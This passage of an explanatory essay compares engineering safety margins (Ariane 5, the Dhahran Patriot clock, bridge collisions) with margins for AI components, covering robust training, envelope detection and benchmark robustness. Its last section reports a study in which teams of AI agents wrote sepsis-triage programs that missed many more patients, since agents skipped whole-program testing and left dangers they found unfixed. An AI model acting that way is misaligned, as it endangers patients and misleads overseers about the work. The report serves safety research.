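A strength calculation for the plates would have exposed the error at any time, including when the state planned the extra concrete. Inspectors also had a visible clue, since photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some of the plates had already bowed. But a plate could have been bowed since construction, and inspectors had no calculation that would have given them reason to worry.

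### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Software reused from its predecessor, Ariane 4, caused the failure. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software ran in the unit that measured Ariane 5's position and motion. One step converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number always stayed below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engines hard to one side.

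The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to save computing time. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a "large margin of safety". This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to the decision at several contractual levels, but the reasoning was so hard to find in the documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find it.

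They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody compared the old limits with the new velocities. In the tests before launch, engineers replaced the unit with a simulation of its output. A ground test of the real unit, using simulated data from the new flight path, would have revealed the fault. The inquiry later reproduced the failure this way.

The calculation that failed was for aligning the unit before launch and served no purpose at that point in the flight. On earlier rockets, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not need this feature.

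### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced this failure to the battery's clock.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer kept only 24 bits. The resulting error was about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it added up to

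3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. After detecting a missile, the radar predicts where the missile will appear next and searches only a small region around that point. The auditors calculated that after 100 hours this region had shifted by 687 metres, so the radar searched the wrong place and the computer discarded the target as a false alarm.

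Patriot's designers expected a mobile system that would defend against aircraft and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, it faced much faster missiles and stayed in place for days. Programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion for tracking fast missiles, but only in some parts of the program. Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that a steady clock error largely cancels out when the computer subtracts one time from another. With two conversions in use, the errors no longer cancelled.

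Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks earlier. Their data showed that the search region shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous use. The Patriot project office assumed that American crews did not run the system for much longer than eight hours. On 21 February it warned them about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

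Restarting the Patriot's computer resets the clock and takes about a minute. Operators could have controlled the error by logging the hours since the last restart and restarting at least every eight hours. That might still not have saved the soldiers. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, has argued that Patriots destroyed few if any Scuds in that war.

### Eroded assumptions that did no harm

After a bridge falls, investigators look for an assumption that no longer held, and old structures have many of these. How much it means to find one depends on how common they are in structures that are still standing.

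The 68 bridges provide a rare chance to do this. Of the 36 with results by November 2025, 14 (39 percent) were over the threshold, and all of them were still standing. If every bridge that a ship brings down were over the threshold, being over it would be at most about 2.6 times as common among collapsed bridges as among old bridges in general. That is useful but fairly weak evidence. The size of the excess is more informative, and the Key Bridge was at almost 30 times the threshold. Even if all 14 bridges were as exposed as the Key Bridge, we would expect only about one collapse among them every 24 years.

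Scour shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. After a highway bridge over Schoharie Creek in New York collapsed in 1987, killing ten people, FHWA asked the states to assess their existing bridges for scour. At one point, owners listed about 2,700 bridges as critical because of observed scour and about 18,000 more because of calculations. Wardhana and Hadipriono's survey implies about 22 failures a year from floods and scour. Even if all of these were listed bridges, only about 1 in 1,000 of the listed bridges would have failed each year.

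In the software cases too, the flaw became dangerous only when the conditions of use changed. Ariane 4 flew safely with the same unprotected variables, and Patriot batteries that frequently moved or restarted had no trouble with their clocks.

Some problems were found in time. In March 2008 Minnesota closed the DeSoto Bridge in St. Cloud after inspectors, alerted by the I-35W collapse, found bowed gusset plates there. The Delaware Memorial Bridge got its new dolphins because earlier accidents led its owner to study the risk. Other problems caused only minor harm. MarineLink's *USCG Warns Shipowners to Verify Air Draft, Avoid Bridge Strike* (2026) reports a Coast Guard safety alert from November 2026 about a ship whose antenna hit a bridge. The crew had calculated the ship's height from outdated plans that didn't show the antenna. Nobody collects such cases systematically, and an owner who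 quietly strengthens a bridge has little reason to publicise the weakness.

Engineers can also overestimate a danger. In 1978, the engineer William LeMessurier concluded that diagonal winds could bring down the Citicorp tower in New York, because the contractor had used bolts where the design assumed welds. He had steel plates secretly welded over the bolted joints. The case is a standard example of an error caught in time, but in 2019 engineers at the US standards institute NIST studied wind on a building with the same unusual shape, and their results suggested that diagonal winds were no worse for it than winds blowing straight at a face. The repair was cheap compared with a collapse, so it may have been the right decision even if the danger was smaller than LeMessurier thought.

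People identified some of these weaknesses before the failures, not only in hindsight. The Key Bridge owner's representative described the bridge's weakness 18 years before it collapsed, and the Israelis reported the Patriot's drift before the attack. But the same committees and project offices presumably also heard many warnings about failures that never happened, and no one has counted those. A warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many at the time.

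A fairer test is whether the missing check already existed and whether safe structures also pass it. The AASHTO calculation does well on both counts. It had been in print for 33 years when the *Dali* hit the bridge, and so far more old bridges have passed it than failed. A strength check of the gusset plates also does well, since it used ordinary methods and most bridges would have passed it. The Patriot case is less clear. A 100-hour test run is an obvious idea to anyone who knows that the clock drifts, but a test planner in 1990 would have had to pick it from hundreds of possible tests.

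## What a safety margin can mean for an AI component

An engineer can calculate a bridge pier's safety margin against a ship collision by subtracting the force of the impact from the pier's strength, because both are forces. A trained model has an error rate rather than a strength, and that rate depends on the inputs it receives, so anyone who wants to give it a margin must first decide which two quantities to compare.

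Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, suggested comparing the model with the best one that a better-informed designer could have chosen. They call the result a safety reserve. Let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know about the difference between training and use, such as how often the system will work at night. R(h, θ) is the average loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest loss that a designer who knew θ could have achieved. The designer picks the model with the smallest value of

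max_θ [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

where the maximum covers every θ that the designer considers possible. This difference is the counterpart of a safety margin. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the counterpart of a safety factor. In both cases a small number is good, whereas a bridge should have a large margin.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety margin" for the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. That difference is useful to know, but it isn't measured against the level of performance at which the system becomes unsafe. A detector whose performance drops from 99.9 to 99 percent may be unsafe in an aircraft, while a larger drop, from 90 to 80 percent, may be harmless in a photo album.

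### The allowed shift as a load factor

Suppose a company can choose between two pedestrian detectors for a delivery robot, with these invented error rates:

| | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 percent | 20 percent |
| Model B | 2 percent | 8 percent |

If the robot does 5 percent of its work at night, model A is wrong in 1.95 percent of cases and model B in 2.30 percent, so A looks better. But the company may not be sure of the 5 percent. If it wants to allow for up to 20 percent, it should compare the models at 20 percent, where A is wrong in 4.8 percent of cases and B in 3.2 percent. It then picks B, whose error rate is 0.35 percentage points higher than A's if the share of night work stays at 5 percent.

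Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. The designer draws up a set of input distributions around the training data and picks the model that does best under the worst of them:

min_h max_Q (average loss of h under Q)

where Q runs over the set. The size of the set takes the place of a load factor. The company multiplied the expected share of night work by 4, much as the Eurocodes multiply a snow load by 1.5. With a factor below about 1.5, it would still have picked A.

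The safety reserve also favours B, which is at most 0.35 points worse than the better model at any share of night work, while A is up to 1.6 points worse. DRO and the safety reserve can disagree when some conditions are hard for every model. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 1 percent in clear weather and 30 percent in heavy rain. One model achieves 5 percent and 30 percent, and another 1 percent and 32 percent. DRO over all weather picks the first, which is four points worse in clear weather but two points better in rain. The safety reserve picks the second, which is never more than two points worse than the best possible. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) favours the safety reserve's rule because that rule ignores errors that no model could avoid. But the people near the robot face the total risk, and if every model fails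 at least 30 percent of the time in heavy rain, the company should probably keep the robot indoors.

Choosing the size of the set is harder than in this example. A small set may not contain the conditions the model will meet, while a large one makes the model more conservative. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off in a mathematical bound in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible without information about the coming shift. They find that DRO works well when the designer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction. When the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. It sets a tolerable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow beyond that level as conditions move away from the training data.

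A common shortcut is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent confidence. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, see no reason why that figure should lead to good performance. They prefer to plot the average cost of each solution against its sensitivity to errors in the assumed distribution, and let the decision maker choose a point on the curve. For one common family of sets, with size ε, the worst-case cost is approximately

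average cost + √ε × standard deviation of the cost

as long as ε is small. Scatter therefore sets the price of robustness, as it does for a beam. But the writers of structural codes could copy the reliability of buildings that had stood for decades. The designer of a new AI component has no such record, so the size of the set is mostly a matter of judgement.

### What robust training costs in accuracy

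The trade-off can be small when the designer knows which cases are at risk. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. They divided the images into four groups by hair colour and gender, and compared ordinary training with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over those groups.

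| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 percent | 41.1 percent |
| DRO, trained to the end | 94.7 percent | 41.1 percent |
| DRO, stopped early | 91.8 percent | 88.3 percent |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 47 points, while average accuracy fell by three. DRO did not help in the middle row, because the network had learned to classify every training image correctly, including all the blond men, which left no weak group to improve. Worst-group accuracy there was 100 percent on the training images but 41 percent on new ones. DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

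Without group labels, robust methods lose more of the mean score for each point they add to the worst score. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares such methods on five collections of tabular data. An ordinary network had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst score of 44.7. One version of DRO lowered the mean by 2.1 points and raised the worst score by 3.2. Another, which measures the size of the set differently, lowered both, to 69.0 and 43.2, so a robust method can reduce accuracy without adding any margin.

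*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) comes closest to a load test. It measures accuracy on the celebrity photographs as the mix of groups moves further from equal, always in the direction that lowers accuracy most. The table also shows JTT, a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the images the first network got wrong.

| Mix of groups | Ordinary training | JTT |
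|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 95.3 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Equal | 81.2 percent | 85.0 percent |
| Up to 0.05 from equal | 73.8 percent | 83.3 percent |
| Up to 0.5 from equal | 57.8 percent | 81.5 percent |
| Any mix | 44.9 percent | 79.7 percent |

JTT scores 7.5 points lower than ordinary training under the original conditions and higher under all the others. A designer who knew the mix would never change should choose ordinary training, but that choice would rely on the mix staying controlled.

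These tests only vary how often each known group appears. Real shifts can also change how the inputs relate to the outcome. After a new marketing campaign, for example, the behaviour that used to precede a customer's departure may no longer do so. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests several robust methods on real data about departing customers and hospital deaths, and reports only modest gains over ordinary training.

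### More time outside the envelope

A component's total risk can grow even if the component stays exactly the same. Suppose an AI component fails once in a million hours inside its design envelope, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and once in 100 hours outside it, a rate of 10⁻². The formula for a control that may fail applies here too, with q as the share of time that the component spends outside. If q is 1 in 100,000, the total rate is

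0.99999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.00001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

If q grows to 1 in 1,000, the rate is

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is ten times as high. For a component that runs all year, this is the difference between about five minutes outside the envelope and about nine hours. A company that repeated its original tests would get the same result as before, since the model hasn't changed. Nor would the owner of a single unit be likely to notice, because the average time between failures would still be about ten years.

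The calculation also shows where to spend money. After the change, about 91 percent of the risk comes from the nine hours outside the envelope. Making the model ten times as reliable inside the envelope would reduce the total by only 8 percent. A runtime monitor that safely stops the system nine out of ten times it leaves the envelope would reduce the total by more than 80 percent, to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. However, this calculation requires knowing the rate of 10⁻² outside the envelope, and developers rarely test as thoroughly there as inside it.

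### Why tuning uses up slack

Optimising a system for its expected conditions can make it fragile in slightly different ones. Control engineers learned this in the 1970s from LQG, a method for designing automatic controllers for aircraft and other machines. Given a mathematical description of the machine, its random disturbances and its sensor noise, LQG produces the controller with the lowest average penalty for errors and control effort. Engineers had already proved that in a simpler version, where the controller knows the machine's exact state, the machine stays stable even if the controller's corrections are half or twice as strong as intended. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG guarantees no such margin.

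Doyle proved this with a counterexample. Let m be the actual strength of the corrections divided by the strength that the controller assumes. In Doyle's example, the machine can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4) / (2df) < m < 1 + 1 / (df)

Here d grows with the disturbances the designer assumes, f grows with the weight the designer puts on accuracy, and both are larger than 4. If both are 10, the corrections can be at most 1 percent stronger or 8 percent weaker than assumed. This tolerance shrinks toward zero as the designer asks for more accuracy and assumes larger disturbances.

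The proof is about LQG controllers and doesn't carry over to neural networks. It also doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margin of each design, because optimality alone doesn't guarantee one. He thought they might recover some margin by adding made-up noise to the calculation, though the controller would then perform slightly worse under the expected conditions.

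Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe a similar effect in a model of a forest. A forester plants trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks. A spark burns the whole block of trees it lands in. If the forester knows where sparks tend to fall, the best plan puts many firebreaks there and few elsewhere.

A design tuned to expected conditions can do worse than a simpler one when those conditions change. Suppose a forest has 60 trees in the east and 60 in the west, and the forester can build enough firebreaks to divide it into 12 blocks. Each fire burns the block it starts in. If 96 percent of sparks fall in the east, the best plan is ten blocks of 6 trees in the east and two blocks of 30 in the west. The average fire then burns 0.96 × 6 + 0.04 × 30, or about 7 trees, compared with 10 if all 12 blocks were equal. But if the climate changes and half the sparks fall in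 the west, the average fire burns 18 trees under the tuned plan and still burns 10 with equal blocks.

Carlson and Doyle call systems like the tuned forest highly optimised. Such systems are robust to the hazards they were designed for but very sensitive to others, including small flaws such as a single tree growing in a firebreak. Carlson and Doyle list the Ariane 5 crash among their examples. They say engineers commonly protect themselves by accepting less than the highest yield, as a forester does by planting fewer trees and leaving more gaps.

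Trained models have a counterpart to the big western blocks. The National Academies explain that statistical learning gets a low overall error rate partly by accepting more errors on rare cases, which works well while those cases stay rare. Tuning doesn't always reduce the margin, since a developer can also tune a model for a wide range of conditions, but the developer then has to collect data for that range and accept somewhat worse performance in the most common cases.

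### Where the comparison with structures breaks down

A heavier load is worse for a bridge, so an engineer can add 50 percent to the expected load and check the design again. Camera images can differ from the training images in brightness, blur, viewpoint or the objects they show, and no natural scale combines these differences into one number. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs such a number to define the size of its set of distributions, so its users have to choose how to measure difference, and the choice affects the result. This is why two versions of DRO performed so differently on the same tabular data.

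Designers can also leave out a dimension altogether. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a take-off component with a stated speed limit of Mach 0.4, or 40 percent of the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this during take-off, so the designers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement, which they might discover only in operation. Bridge engineers have the same problem. The design code for the Key Bridge, for example, didn't mention ships. Designers of AI components face the problem to a greater degree, because a street scene can vary in far more ways than the load on a bridge pier.

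A related objection is that training doesn't strengthen a model evenly, whereas extra steel in a beam usually helps against any load that bends it. When Sagawa and colleagues put a stronger penalty on large weights in ordinary training, average accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose from 94.8 to 95.8 percent, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 41.1 to 37.8 percent.

Copies of a model also fail together. Two beams from the same factory differ slightly, so one may hold where the other breaks, but a trained model that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input. If a new kind of scooter confuses one car, it will confuse every car in the fleet that sees it in the same way, and a second copy of the model in the same car would help no more than Ariane 5's backup unit did. The main argument for using probabilities in structural codes is therefore weaker for AI models,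 because it relies on failure rates calculated from many structures with independent weaknesses. A fleet's failures come in clusters, and its record can look excellent until the cars encounter something new that confuses them.

### When only data define the envelope

The hardest objection to answer is that the envelope may exist only in the training data, as with the driverless car. The National Academies point out that training examples can never cover every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the model producing reasonable outputs for inputs that fall between them. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs also assume that the training data vary in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

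Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to recover the envelope from the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, surround each recorded condition i with a smooth bump α_i, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. They combine the bumps into a single score for any new condition x:

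α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · …

A condition's score is high if at least one recorded condition is close to it. The condition counts as inside if its score exceeds a threshold, which was set using held-out data so that the method would wrongly exclude about 10 percent of similar conditions.

They tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelope they knew. The part of the system that handles climbing and descending had 622,110 recorded conditions. More than 99 percent of the test points that the method accepted were inside the envelope. But it accepted only 59 percent of the points that were inside, and 46 percent for the part that handles turns, because the records didn't cover large areas of the envelope. A simpler approach, which draws the tightest boundary around all the data that never curves inward, did much worse in a region they had deliberately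 excluded. It accepted 55 percent of the points there, while the new method accepted 4 percent, or 0.6 percent once they had supplied examples from that region.

The method is cautious, as a margin should be, and a falling score could warn an operator before the system leaves the envelope. Its main limitation, as Christensen and colleagues say, is that it shows where the data are dense rather than where operation is safe. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, the envelope includes it. This could make erosion worse. If an operator regularly exceeded a limit and the developer updated the envelope every year from the latest records, the breach would become part of the envelope without anyone having assessed it.

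### Putting the margin around the model

Most of these objections apply to a margin inside the model. Engineers can still measure speeds, distances and times in the system around it and build margins into them. The National Academies give the example of a car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down, and if the object is unfamiliar and might move, leave it plenty of room. This works even though nobody can say how different the object is from the training data.

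*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system where such margins are easy to calculate. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and a neural network warns the crew if it finds one. The network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to find the sign. At half the speed, reacting and braking take only 28 metres, so the same network has more than 7 seconds, about six times as long.

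A second detection method can also help if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if the radar misses 1 in 20 of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because both work poorly in heavy rain, they both miss 1 obstacle in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. Separate accuracy figures are therefore not enough, and the designer has to measure how often the two fail together.

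The model can also withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that a model's confidence is fairly meaningless where there is little or no training data, so they would send every case with a rare combination of inputs to a person. This works only if the person has time to respond. A radiologist can look at a scan again the next day, but a car that meets an obstacle at full speed needs an automatic way to stop.

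For business decisions, Gotoh and colleagues similarly advise changing the system as well as the decision when robustness is expensive. For example, a shop that cannot predict demand can arrange to return unsold goods to its supplier, which makes a bad forecast less costly.

The weakness of these margins, like that of the empty lane on a bridge, is that someone has to maintain them. An airline in a hurry may let its pilots taxi faster, and a company may assign fewer people to check uncertain cases. Their advantage is that an inspector can measure a taxiing speed, unlike the distance between a street scene and a training set.

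### From a safety target to an error rate

Pai also works out how accurate the network has to be. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. This target is fairly lenient because the pilot is also looking for signs. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system raises the alarm if it finds the sign in at least 6 of them. If it misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no alarm is

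P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target is met exactly when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai sets the limit at 10 percent, which gives a P of about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of what the target allows.

This is a margin in the engineer's sense, with a known point of failure, but it can disappear quickly. If worn signs or a dirty lens raise p from 10 to 20 percent, P rises to about 39 in 10,000. Doubling the miss rate for single images makes the system miss almost 80 times as many signs.

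Part of the margin also has to cover errors in testing. Pai wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is more than 1.2 percentage points from the true rate. That tolerance is half the gap between 10 and 12.4 percent. Meeting this requirement takes 26,393 independent test images.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent. They show the same sign in the same light, within about a second. In the worst case, the network finds the sign in all of them or in none, and a miss rate of 10 percent per image means the system misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set the requirements, not to show that a network meets them. A tester could show that by counting whole approaches to a sign. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show with 95 percent confidence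 that the system meets the target, but only for the mix of airports, weather and signs in the test.

### Buffers before a capability threshold

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face a related problem if they set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Tests are imprecise and models can improve between them, so a cautious developer would add those safeguards while test results are still somewhat below the threshold.

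The size of that buffer should depend on at least two quantities. Suppose a threshold corresponds to a score of 50 on some test. The test has a standard error of 4 points, and the model could gain up to 10 points before the next test. To be 95 percent confident of not passing the threshold unnoticed, the developer should act at a score of

50 − 10 − 1.645 × 4 ≈ 33

The developer can estimate the standard error by repeating the test. The 10 points are a forecast, which could be badly wrong if users find better ways to apply the model. The test may also fail to measure the dangerous ability. A developer who states a buffer without figures like these is much like the engineers who used a single safety factor before the 1960s, but has far less experience to base it on.

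## Experiments outside the conditions AI components were built for

Researchers in Japan found the limit of one steel building's safety margin by shaking it until it collapsed. Other researchers test AI components similarly, by feeding them inputs from conditions the training data did not cover and counting the errors. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten such tests built from real data, including wildlife photographs, satellite images and online comments.

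One of the ten tests concerns breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A model classifies small squares of tissue from microscope slides by whether they contain tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses the same test and describes the data. The training set has 302,436 squares from 30 slides at three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 other squares from the same 30 slides, and another has 85,054 squares from ten slides at a fourth hospital. Half of the squares in each set show tumour, so guessing would score 50 percent.

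The models scored 93.2 percent at the familiar hospitals and 70.3 percent at the new one. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes how a slide looks without changing the disease. But the 23-point gap may overstate the effect of changing hospitals. The first test reuses the training slides, so the models might also have scored lower on new slides from the same hospitals, and the fourth hospital's slides may be harder. With only ten slides from one new hospital, the test is also weak evidence of how the models would perform at a fifth.

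Koh and colleagues checked whether the test data was simply harder in four of the other tests. They kept the test images fixed and replaced some of the training data with data from the new conditions. Performance at finding heads of wheat in photographs rose from 49.6 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy at classifying land use in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 percent. The new conditions were therefore learnable, and more varied training data closed the gap, but someone has to collect that data before the conditions change.

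Special training methods did not make up for missing data. At the fourth hospital, three methods designed for such shifts scored 59.5, 64.2 and 68.4 percent, while ordinary training scored 70.3 percent. One of the three, distributionally robust optimisation, did help with detecting abusive online comments. It raised accuracy for the worst group from 56 to 70 percent, but the training data for that task already contained all the groups.

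### A margin for tissue images

Pathologists now use much larger models, which developers train on huge collections of unlabelled tissue images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested still strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. Only one encoded biological features more strongly than the hospital, and the difference was slight.

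Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, turned this into a margin for each image. A model represents every image as a list of numbers, so they could measure distances between images. For each image, they calculated

margin = (d_H − d_T) / (d_H + d_T)

where d_T is the average distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. If the margin is positive, the tissue matters more than the hospital. A margin of 0.2 means that the misleading neighbours are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones.

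On images of lymph nodes, 13 of 20 models had a positive median margin. The best two both had a median of 0.20, but the margin was zero or negative on 13 percent of images for one and 22 percent for the other. For every model, the average margin on the worst tenth of images was negative. On two other collections of images, nearly all the medians were positive, but the average for the worst tenth was still negative for every model. An engineer who looked only at the median would miss these negative margins. To avoid this kind of error, nuclear engineers rate a plant by a cautious lower limit on its strength.

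Poor margins are hard to detect from accuracy alone. Hibou-L had the worst margins, with a median of −0.44, yet it told tumour from normal tissue 97 percent of the time, matching one of the two models with the best margins. It could do this because it could compare an image with similar tissue from the same hospital. The weakness appears when the hospital is a clue to the diagnosis in the training data, for example because one hospital contributed most of the cancers. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on such data, and those built on models with better margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 at hospitals in the training data and 0.64 at new ones.

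Size alone does not seem to help, since Hibou-B, a smaller version of Hibou-L, had a much better median of −0.09. Grisi and colleagues tested only differences between hospitals, and their method cannot find a nuisance factor that nobody has named and labelled in advance.

### Right once and right every time

General-purpose models can also fail after much smaller changes than a move to another hospital. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four that share a task but differ in names, layout or other details.

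The researchers ran each question six times. They used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 percent | 97.9 percent | 92.4 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 percent | 97.9 percent | 85.8 percent |
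| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 percent | 97.0 percent | 80.5 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 percent | 95.3 percent | 73.7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 percent | 94.2 percent | 63.0 percent |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when all 16 answers had to be right.

The 86 percent is closer to a safety margin than an average over single tries, which measures how often a model is right on the questions as written but not how close it is to being wrong. The stricter score shows whether a small change that shouldn't matter, or simply another run, causes an error. If so, the model has practically no margin on that task, even if it got the original question right. The score still records only a pass or fail on each task, because nobody kept changing the questions until the model failed, as engineers do with the shaking in an earthquake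 test.

GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few questions almost every time. As a result, it gets all 16 answers right much more often than the 70 percent or so expected if its errors were independent. For the same reason, giving it four tries raises the chance of at least one right answer by only 0.1 points.

A second model may not help much either. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions combined.

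Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong at least once, so the models would presumably do better on everyday questions. People without tools answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly on one attempt. They did not take the repeated test, but someone who made errors independently at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five.

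Newer models have narrowed the gap quickly. The strict score rose from 83.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The exam does not show which changes in training were responsible.

More reasoning before answering helps mainly with text and symbols. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. Misreading the image accounted for about three quarters of all wrong answers. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger visual gap on tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96 percent. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test.

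### The same model in a team

Sometimes only the way people use a model changes, while the model and its task stay the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents working alone with teams of agents. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Each team had one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

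In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both on the 100 test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95 percent of the 28 sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

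With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs by agents working alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing a single agent.

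Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix dangers they found, because each had its own part to write. Across the five models, a single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result beforehand, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

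Mutual reviews and a group chat did not reliably help, just as discussion alone had achieved little in Baltimore's harbour committee. The best remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. The tasks also forced a trade-off, and the teams' programs missed more patients but cost less. Calling that worse means accepting the single agent's choice as the standard, as Srinivasan and colleagues do. That standard seems reasonable for sepsis, where a missed case was fatal.

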